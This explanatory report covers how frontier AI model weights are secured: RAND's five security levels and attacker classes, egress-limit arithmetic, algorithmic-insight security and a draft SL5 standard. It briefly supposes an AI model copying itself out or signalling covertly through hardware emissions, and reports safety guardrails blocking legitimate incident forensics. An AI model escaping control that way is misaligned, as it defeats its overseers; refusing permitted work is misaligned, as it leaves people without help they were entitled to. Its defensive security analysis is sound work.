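# Security levels for frontier model weights, and how custody of a model could be transferred under independent supervision

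## What are model weights, and what does it mean to have custody of them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. The company that trained the model, its developer, stores them as files, and a computer that loads the files can run the model. Anyone who obtains a usable copy can therefore run it without the developer's permission or the controls on the developer's own service. Protecting the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, has become a field of security with its own graded standards. RAND, a US research organisation, distinguishes five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop. Much less work has been done on how a developer could hand a model over to another party. It might have to do so if the model proved dangerous, with an independent supervisor verifying the transfer, but nobody appears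 to have published a tested procedure.

### What the files contain and how large they are

A language model converts text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The weights, also called parameters, are mostly the numbers used as multipliers. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the output. Running the model also requires suitable chips and a program that sets the order of the calculations, but a competent team can write the program and rent the chips. The weights are harder to replace. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

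Most copies are stored in data centres, close to the chips that use them. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group working on the highest of RAND's levels, added that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected them to do this less. Even without the laptops, a single model exists in many places, because a developer saves intermediate versions during training, keeps backups, and loads a separate copy into the memory of each group of servers that answers users.

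The size of the file follows from two quantities:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The weights of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fill two terabytes. Storing each number less precisely, in one byte, halves the file but makes the model somewhat worse, which a thief may well accept. Transferring the two-terabyte file over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer imposes an egress limit (a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time) of ten gigabytes a day, transferring the same file takes 200 days.

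The large size of model weights helps the defender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies an attacker who already controls the server that runs a model and tries to smuggle the weights out to an accomplice. Copying weights out of the systems meant to hold them is called exfiltration. According to the paper, the defender also benefits because the server's normal work, multiplying matrices and producing text, is predictable. The attacker's main advantage is that a great deal of data leaves the server legitimately, because users make an enormous number of calls to the model every day. The paper does not cover uploads through a developer's laptop or physical theft of the machine, where size is a weaker obstacle because two terabytes fit on a portable drive.

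### Using a model and holding it

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's service. The request goes to a data centre, the model computes an answer there, and only the answer comes back. The developer can screen and record the request, block the answer or close the account. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can reach, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights anyone may download. Some developers also let customers use a programming interface to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further on their own examples. These customers can use the modified model but do not receive its weights.

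An incident in July 2026 shows why this difference matters. An AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other organisations, and the company's staff wanted an AI model to help analyse the attack. According to Fortune (2026), they first tried two models from the US developer Anthropic, whose safety guardrails blocked a large part of the work. They then turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights are public, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, including credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system), inside the company's environment, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face was the victim and used the weights for legitimate forensic work, but a criminal who had the same weights could use them just as freely and privately.

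### Why a stolen copy matters

The evidence on what people can do with a copy of a model's weights comes from openly released models, but it also applies to stolen ones because the files are the same kind. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and someone who holds the weights can reverse that training. Bengio and colleagues describe three methods: fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose, deleting the parts of the code that prevent such use, and undoing the earlier safety training. They note that many users lack the skill or the motive to do this. They worry about highly motivated malicious actors, a group that almost by definition includes anyone who steals weights.

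The developer also cannot withdraw a thief's access, because closing an account has no effect on a machine the developer does not control. When weights circulate openly, hosting platforms can take down their listings, which deters casual users but leaves existing copies working. Takedowns do not affect a thief who keeps the file private.

The developer may also fail to notice a theft. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, and the model goes on answering users as before, so detection depends on logs and on somebody reading them correctly. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company at first reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models. Although it already knew it had an intruder, it took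 almost five weeks to correct that report. On 9 November, after outside investigators had examined the case, it reported that the intruder had reached "incomplete model weights" in a limited set of accounts.

The damage done by stealing a model depends partly on which models are already freely available. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, open models would largely catch up with a stolen model within months, which is a reason to limit spending on guarding an ordinary model for years. This reason is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has yet, because defenders may need those months to prepare.

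### Other ways to lose control of a model's abilities

News reports often use "model theft" for several different events, and the remedies differ.

Criminals can steal access to a model without stealing its weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes "LLMjacking", in which attackers hijack a company's account with a model provider and resell the use of it. Investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Revoking the stolen credential ends the misuse.

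Distillation also leaves the weights in place, but its results last. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up much of the older one's behaviour. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but doing it with a competitor's model is disputed. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages under 700 exchanges an account, few enough that a single account might not look unusual. These are a competitor's claims, and US developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. US government agencies have since made similar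 accusations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning about six China-based firms and campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The distilling company ends up with a new set of weights that imitates the original in the areas it asked about. The original developer can close the accounts, but it cannot remove what the new model has already learned.

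A thief can steal research ideas without taking a model. Thiergart calls these ideas "algorithmic secrets" and considers them harder to protect than weights, because one may be only a couple of lines of code. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a two-terabyte transfer for months would not stop an employee from describing an idea in an email or remembering it. The thief still has to pay to train a model, but may develop one sooner, and may also learn enough about the victim's systems to sabotage them.

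Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, deliberately publish weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues credit this practice with letting researchers inspect the models, poorer institutions build on them, and users keep sensitive data on their own devices. As with stolen weights posted online, nobody can recall the copies. But the developer chose to release them, and could test the model beforehand with release in mind.

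### The three parts of custody

Custody of a model means effective control over every usable copy of its weights, the keys that unlock them, and who may use them. The custodian at any given moment is the party that controls all three.

Copies of the weights include backups, intermediate versions and any weights held in the memory of running servers. A company that controls the main file but has forgotten a backup at an outside supplier does not have full custody.

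Keys matter because a developer can encrypt the files. A storage company that holds an encrypted backup without the key can lose or delete it, but cannot run the model. This protection ordinarily lapses when the model is in use, because the chips calculate with decrypted numbers, which anyone who fully controls the machine may be able to read. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by shielding data inside protected hardware while a program works on it. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what AI security most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, so the list is not disinterested, but it does indicate that specialists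 consider the protection of weights in use unfinished.

The third part, authority over use, is organisational. It covers who may start the model, for which users and purposes, and who may retrain it or change its safeguards. A board of directors can forbid all use of a model, but an administrator who has both the file and the key can still run it. A body that has authority over use but controls neither the files nor the keys depends on the cooperation of whoever has them.

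Ownership differs from custody because it is a legal claim. Meta owns its Llama models and attaches restrictive licence conditions to them, but it does not have custody of them, because the weights sit on machines all over the world that Meta cannot switch off. Business arrangements also separate the two. Fireworks stored customers' unfinished models on systems it operated, while an outside cloud provider, which suffered a separate breach on 23 October, hosted some of Fireworks' own development machines. Each party controlled part of this chain, and a customer could learn of a problem only when its provider reported it. According to Greig, Notion, a software company, heard from Fireworks on 2 November.

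Custody of a model includes the power to grant and revoke access to it. Subscribers, customers who fine-tune the model through an interface, and outside testers may all use it intensively, but they do not have custody, because they lose access as soon as the custodian revokes their credentials.

Under this definition, custody can be lost without passing to anyone else. After a theft, neither the developer nor the thief controls every usable copy. After an open release, no party has custody, and no later agreement between companies or governments can restore it.

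### Why a file does not change hands like an object

Transferring a model means copying its weights to the recipient and then deleting the sender's original, because sending a file leaves the original in place. The recipient can confirm the copying by inspecting what arrived, but this doesn't show whether the sender deleted the original. When a museum lends a painting, by contrast, the borrower's possession of it proves that the museum no longer has it.

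Both sides can easily confirm that the recipient has an exact copy of the weights. Each computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and they check that the results match. A match doesn't show how many other copies exist. Searching the sender's machines for the same fingerprint would find exact duplicates but miss a version that had been fine-tuned, stored at lower precision or encrypted, any of which might still be usable. Proving that every other copy is gone is the hardest step in any handover, and it depends on evidence about the sender's systems and people as well as the file.

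### The public record of weight thefts

In 2022, intruders broke into NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and stole model files that later leaked online. There may have been more thefts than the known cases, but it is hard to tell how many, because thieves gain from secrecy, companies have commercial reasons to say little, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

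No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights appears to have become public in 2026 as of mid-November, though two related incidents did. According to Hugging Face's statement on the July break-in, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The statement does not list weights among them.

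The Fireworks breach comes closer, because the company publicly admitted that an outsider reached weights in its care. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as confirming that the early October intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Fireworks is a hosting company, however, and the models belonged to its customers. Published reports do not establish whether "incomplete" means models still in training or files with parts missing, or whether the attackers left with anything they could run. Fireworks has linked the activity to a group that makes its money by reselling access to models, which suggests that credentials were the main target. Its investigation was still open in mid-November.

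## What do the five security levels mean?

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by resources and defined a security level for each. RAND (2024) published the work to give developers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Several developers had already promised to improve security as their models became more dangerous, but the promises lacked concrete plans, and two companies could mean very different things by "strong security". The vocabulary is still in use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers and data centre operators, are working on a technical standard for the highest level.

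Nevo and colleagues deal only with the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They do not cover tampering with a model, misuse through the developer's own service, or ways to limit damage after a theft, although they consider all of these important. They also do not decide which models deserve protection.

### Five classes of attacker

The classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), describe an operation rather than the people behind it, so a capable hacker group belongs in a lower class when it attacks companies at random than when it pursues one target for months. Each class includes all the capabilities of the classes below it.

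| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead |
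| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

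A state's resources include legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC4 and OC5 teams include specialists in human intelligence gathering and physical operations as well as hacking. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The budgets understate what a state can do, because it has often already paid for its tools and can reuse them at little extra cost.

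OC3 is the least uniform class because it includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. An insider, such as a senior member of the research team, has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but can already reach sensitive systems. The two share a class because a developer has to invest about the same amount to defend against either, even though the measures only partly overlap.

### What each level promises

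Each security level is defined by the class of attacker it should stop. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateur attempts. At SL2 it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, at SL3 cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.

An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the few operations that the most capable states care about most. This is a weaker claim than in the first four definitions, which predict how an attack will probably end, because it requires only that a reasonable person could say the system would stop most of these operations. The caution was reasonable because *Securing AI Model Weights* describes SL5 as impossible to achieve in 2024, so there was no working example at an AI developer to examine.

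The word "most" in the definitions of SL4 and SL5 also allows for some attacks to succeed. A state that can run more than 100 standard operations a year could fail in many of them and still succeed in others.

### How the authors built the levels

The levels are based largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were government security specialists, security experts from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. Company staff knew the systems best but also had an interest in how demanding the benchmarks became.

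Nevo and colleagues used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. These include outdated software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. They found successful real attacks on digital systems for nearly all of the vectors. They included a few based only on expert testimony, mainly methods that only some states use and newer attacks on AI systems.

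The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. The estimate applies to one operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. Success means only that the attacker gets a step closer to the weights, so a high score doesn't mean the whole theft would probably succeed. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and the published scores are a rough centre of their opinions, not exact averages.

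A measure against a given attack vector first appears at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. The results were then adjusted in further rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping defences in case one fails.

Spare copies of sensitive data in poorly protected places show how this works for a common weakness. The scores from OC1 to OC5 are 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, so even an amateur has some chance and a state will very probably succeed. Countermeasures therefore begin at the bottom:

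- **SL1:** the developer keeps sensitive data internal and encrypts the weights as far as practicable.
- **SL2:** it stores weights only on servers and monitors copies across its network.
- **SL3:** it manages storage centrally and uses dedicated devices.
- **SL4:** it isolates the storage.
- **SL5:** it moves the storage to a completely separate network.

None of this protects a copy that the developer has forgotten, so RAND treats centralising the copies as a precondition for many other controls.

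Side-channel attacks try to infer secret data from the signals computers give off as they work, such as electromagnetic emissions or small differences in timing. The experts gave this vector 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Under the rule, a developer needs no specific defence until SL4, when it shields the storage against the simplest such attacks and bans other devices nearby. At SL5 it also adds noise and time delays to obscure the signals, and makes the model take a constant time to compute its answers. The experts' opinions on side channels varied widely, so the levels assigned to these measures are less certain than they look.

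Nine of the 38 vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, according to the published scores, although the paper gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. The nine include placing an agent among the job candidates and defeating the physical protection built into hardware. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may not have considered them.

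### What a developer adds at each level

The benchmark for each level lists security measures, including all those from the levels below, and is the paper's estimate of the minimum that level requires. The benchmarks cover five settings: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. The last is the closest to a transfer of custody.

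SL1 consists of ordinary good practice. Staff log in with more than a password, administrators install updates and give each person only the access they need, and the company records access to sensitive material. *Securing AI Model Weights* advises companies at this level to buy established security products instead of developing their own.

SL2 applies the same kind of practice thoroughly. The developer encrypts weights whenever it moves them, keeps the keys in a dedicated management system, restricts entry to its data centres and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. It also has qualified staff available at all times. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

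At SL3 the developer must assume that an attacker may already be inside. It reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who remain work through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also monitors for unusual behaviour, holds its suppliers to its own security standard, and hires an elite outside team to attack it, giving the team access to its designs and code. Two independent layers of security must stand between an attacker and the weights.

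SL4 requires four independent layers of security, because states may know of many undisclosed software flaws. Developers can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for the critical protections, so specialized hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The developer occasionally tests its employees' integrity, vets investors, and gives its security team the authority to refuse compromises on security. RAND expects these measures to reduce productivity and convenience much more than those at lower levels.

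At SL5 the number of layers rises to eight. Except for production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, in rooms where everyone works under supervision. Hardware and software come only from the developer or extremely reliable suppliers, and physical protection extends to executives. If a critical system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if that prolongs the outage. RAND expected developers to need help from the national security community to carry out the full list.

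The authors also picked out eight priorities that frontier developers had not yet fully put into practice in 2024:

- write a security plan that covers every serious way of stealing the weights;
- centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with access;
- harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model;
- set up programmes against insider threats;
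- build several layers of defence;
- hire outside teams that realistically imitate the relevant attackers;
- adopt confidential computing.

Nevo and colleagues thought a company could achieve most of these within about a year if it prioritised them, though confidential computing would be harder. Defences against the most capable states would take longer, perhaps five years. These include physical limits on bandwidth, isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights. They recommended starting early and doubted that companies would do so without outside pressure.

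### How far the levels can be trusted

A security level describes an outcome, and outsiders can hardly observe whether a system has achieved it. An auditor can check whether a developer has installed the listed measures, but experts have to judge whether those measures would stop 100 professionals working for a year. Testing helps at the lower levels, but no hired team could reproduce an operation with 1,000 people and a billion dollars. The absence of known breaches is also weak evidence of security. Many of the national security experts told the authors that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

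The cut-off in the scoring rule raises a further problem. The authors treat a vector with a score of 1 as probably infeasible, but that score allows a success rate of up to 20% for a single operation. If separate attempts each succeed with probability *p*, and the result of one does not affect the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 20% and ten attempts, this comes to about 89%. The real figure would usually be lower, because many vectors with a score of 1 have a chance of success well below the 20% ceiling, and a developer may learn from the first attempt. *Securing AI Model Weights* warns that repeated attempts raise the overall risk. A large population of weak attackers can therefore be more dangerous than its scores suggest.

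Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. RAND gives the example of an otherwise well-secured system with an additional, less secure copy of the weights, which an attacker can steal instead. Similarly, better protection against hackers does not stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights. A developer that reports reaching SL4 in most areas has therefore not reached SL4, and which areas it leaves out matters more than how many it completes.

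The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed on details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Some saw limits on outgoing data as a very useful and cheap defence, but others expected little protection and serious disruption.

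RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and expects them to need correction. The forum essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* says the SL5 list may include more than a developer needs, or not enough, but is still a useful guide. That seems fair, since the lists are good at exposing obvious gaps but much weaker as proof of safety.

The scores are also becoming outdated, because attackers now have capable AI models. In 2024 the authors marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. They did not mark the search for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker, and gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of finding one. Thiergart reported in her 2025 talk that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used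 operating system. By July 2026 an AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face.

The classes can still apply after this change, because each is based on the capability of a team of a certain size. If one person with AI agents can do the work of ten experienced professionals, that person's operation belongs in OC3, whatever it cost. But a developer that chose SL2 because it expected only lone hackers would then face attackers that SL2 was not meant to stop. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain. Until somebody repeats the scoring exercise, the 2024 figures probably understate what small groups can do.

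### Can any defence stop a state's top priority?

In a discussion of the forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, one participant argued that a developer whose AI speeds up its research tenfold should have "state proof security", meaning SL5, for its weights. The participant added that the developer should soon protect its research secrets to the same level and prevent unauthorised use of its models by insiders. The participant thought developers were not on course to do this and would face a huge scramble.

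Another participant replied that security against a determined state does not exist. The first then specified that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. The second thought no measures could achieve that, short of never creating the model, and added that RAND had left out several standard espionage techniques. The first explained that "top priority" meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, but the second still considered it unreasonable to expect two years of protection for a file in use.

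The sceptic also doubted that any company would accept the isolation and the restrictions on suppliers. In the sceptic's experience of formal security work, organisations asked for high assurance, refused the only measure that would provide it, then adopted a much weaker one and called it equivalent. Written levels can encourage this, because people come to treat compliance with a policy as security, even where the policy has gaps.

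Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, takes a position between the two. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that developers cannot protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He finds the view reasonable, since an attacker has many ways in, needs to succeed only once, and may have enormous resources. The Stuxnet attack reportedly cost around a billion dollars, the upper limit of RAND's OC5 budget. But Brundage argues that protection is sometimes worth the effort, and that weights in particular are a good thing to protect.

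The two sides are closer on present systems than they appear in the exchange. RAND itself judged in 2024 that developers could not use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The two sides disagree mainly about a model that a small staff uses on an isolated network, and about whether a company would accept working that way. Neither side has evidence for or against a figure such as 80%, since that would require a record of many comparable attacks, including undetected ones.

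The lower levels would be useful even if defences failed against OC5. Far more groups can mount an OC3 operation than an OC5 one, and even a state can have only a few top priorities. Defences that force an attacker to make stealing a single model one of those priorities will protect many other models. They may also delay the theft, giving defenders time to prepare.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

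*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. The evidence base is smaller than in 2024, with 20 experts, of whom ten took part in a workshop in San Francisco and ten took part remotely. Most of the vectors come from the earlier list, some of them merged or reworded. Six are new, including former employees, conversations designed to draw out information, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

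Unlike weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Even a very important insight may be small enough to pass on in conversation. Workshop participants suggested that an overheard phone call could have leaked the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Many employees need such ideas for their daily work, and outsiders can infer some of them from a product's behaviour. The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials and former employees, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

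A thief who steals insights still has to train a model, but a stolen method may improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Such knowledge limits what a transfer of custody can achieve, because a developer that hands over a model and deletes its own copies still employs people who know how to train a similar one.

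The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so few people or systems hold all of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so an agent who gets hired can reach only one area. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers cannot work on protected insights from home, face limits on travel and may have to live on site.

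A developer can set different security levels for its weights and its insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. It must still protect the weights adequately to protect the insights, because someone who examines the weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them. The experts broadly agreed that the strictest measures would have serious drawbacks, but disagreed about when they would be worth it. Strict compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is how AI research often advances.

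## What would it take to protect weights from the most capable states?

AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what a developer would have to build to withstand such attacks. They wrote the draft, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads. The web edition (SL5 Task Force, 2026) includes a June update but is still version 0.1, which appears to be the latest version.

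The assumed attacker is a top-priority state operation (RAND's class OC5), equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from speeding up research inside the company and less from answering customers, so the company would lose less by isolating the model from the outside world than it would today.

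The developer decides which models need this protection. The standard also covers the software behind them, the data they receive (which an attacker could poison), and their outputs (which a rival could use for distillation).

### Why the draft starts with slow measures

Many high-security organisations in the US work from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft is an overlay that reprints existing controls from this catalogue and adds instructions for AI developers, so a company that already uses the catalogue can easily see which parts are new. For example, one existing control requires organisations, in general terms, to prevent exfiltration and test their defences. Thiergart and colleagues add that the developer must physically limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

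The June edition has 43 controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has 262, designed so that a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months. The SL5 list is shorter because it contains only measures that need years of preparation, such as constructing buildings, getting new features into chips and assembling a vetted workforce. To reach SL5, a developer that carried out all 43 would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. The task force plans to map those controls in later versions.

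The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for the case it worries about most. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, thinks that on the present path AI will probably reach the threshold for automated research before anyone achieves SL5.

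### The air gap and the weight enclaves

Under the draft, the developer trains its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network, and uses them only there. The network may include several buildings, such as a data centre and a research office in San Francisco, with encrypted links between them. Each link runs through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even this would protect a long-distance link from a state.

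Training data and outside code still have to enter the network. They first go to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools search for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review at least a sample of what the tools flag. According to the draft, even the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and a research breakthrough is necessary. The design therefore protects against theft of the weights better than it protects against sabotage.

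Inside this network, a second boundary surrounds the weight enclaves, the isolated areas where systems may use the weights directly. The developer uses them to train, fine-tune and run the model and to study its internal workings. Other systems stay outside and send requests across a guarded connection. If the model designs a research experiment, the experiment runs on a confined machine outside the enclave, which keeps unreviewed code away from the weights.

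Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network directly connects one enclave to another. Files too large for the narrow outgoing connection have to travel on encrypted drives.

A program may run inside an enclave only after the developer has tested it and cryptographically signed it. The AI chips check the signature before running the program. Researchers therefore cannot try out commands in an interactive session with access to the weights.

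Signatures alone do not solve the problem, because an attacker may be able to leak data by running approved operations in an unexpected order. The draft calls this a composition attack and suggests two remedies. The chip could accept only approved sequences of operations, or the developer could merge many small operations into larger blocks and check each block for leaks. It is not yet known whether either would work for everyday training and research.

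### Shielded buildings

The computers and everyone who works on them must be in rooms that meet a subset of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for facilities that hold its most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

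Much of the construction is meant to stop side-channel attacks. Shielding in the walls blocks radio signals from the equipment, and separate power conditioning keeps attackers from inferring the computers' activity from the power lines. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need additional shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues also want this shielding because an advanced AI model might be able to communicate secretly by varying its hardware's emissions. They have not settled whether developers need the full 100 decibels.

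The draft lets the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certify these buildings, in place of a government authority. This is a weakness because the certifier would work for a company that wants to start using an expensive building. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this certification would provide meaningful assurance.

### Encrypted accelerators and what current chips lack

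AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators. An ordinary processor, the host, manages them and may be able to read their memory. Under the draft, the accelerator has to protect itself even from its own host. This is a strict form of confidential computing, and it works as follows:

1. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature and records what it has loaded.
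2. It signs this record with a secret key stored in its hardware. Another computer can verify the signature before sending any sensitive data. This proof is called attestation, and it could also help control the release of keys to a new custodian.
3. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory and only then decrypts them.
4. Accelerators that work together encrypt the data they exchange.
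5. The accelerator encrypts its results before it lets the host reach that memory again.

Attestation proves which software is running, but approved software may still contain flaws. The proof also loses its value if an attacker extracts the secret key. The draft therefore requires protection against physical tampering for the key store and the parts of the chip that calculate with decrypted weights. A chip that detects tampering may erase its sensitive data.

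Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators do not yet meet these requirements. Their main example is Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the host's processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor may get past the accelerator's defences. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to resist, although a state might well place an agent inside a data centre. Finally, current products have no defence against composition attacks.

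Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the owner's need to trust the host's processor and checks the order of operations. It is promising but a long way from a product that developers can buy in large numbers. Manufacturers need years to develop such features and must include them before they finalise a chip's design. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

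A hardware backdoor added in the factory can bypass every other protection, even in a perfect design. Developers would therefore have to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They would also test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Testing a sample can reveal a faulty design, but it could easily miss a few altered chips in a large delivery.

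### The arithmetic of an egress limit

An attacker might defeat all these defences and take control of a machine inside an enclave. The weights would then still have to leave through the outgoing connection, and the time this takes is simple to calculate:

time = file size ÷ transfer rate

A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
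| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | about 5 years |

Hardware enforces the limit, so an attacker who controls the software cannot raise it. The limit also works when nobody notices the theft, and it would slow down an AI model that tried to copy itself out. For these reasons, Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the last line of defence. They do not give a figure for the limit because the right one depends on the model's size and how long the developer wants to keep it safe.

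An attacker can shorten these times. Storing the weights less precisely can halve the file, which cuts the slowest case to about two and a half years. If four enclaves hold copies of the same model, an attacker with access to all four can steal a different quarter from each and finish in a quarter of the time. Developers should therefore calculate the limit for all exits together.

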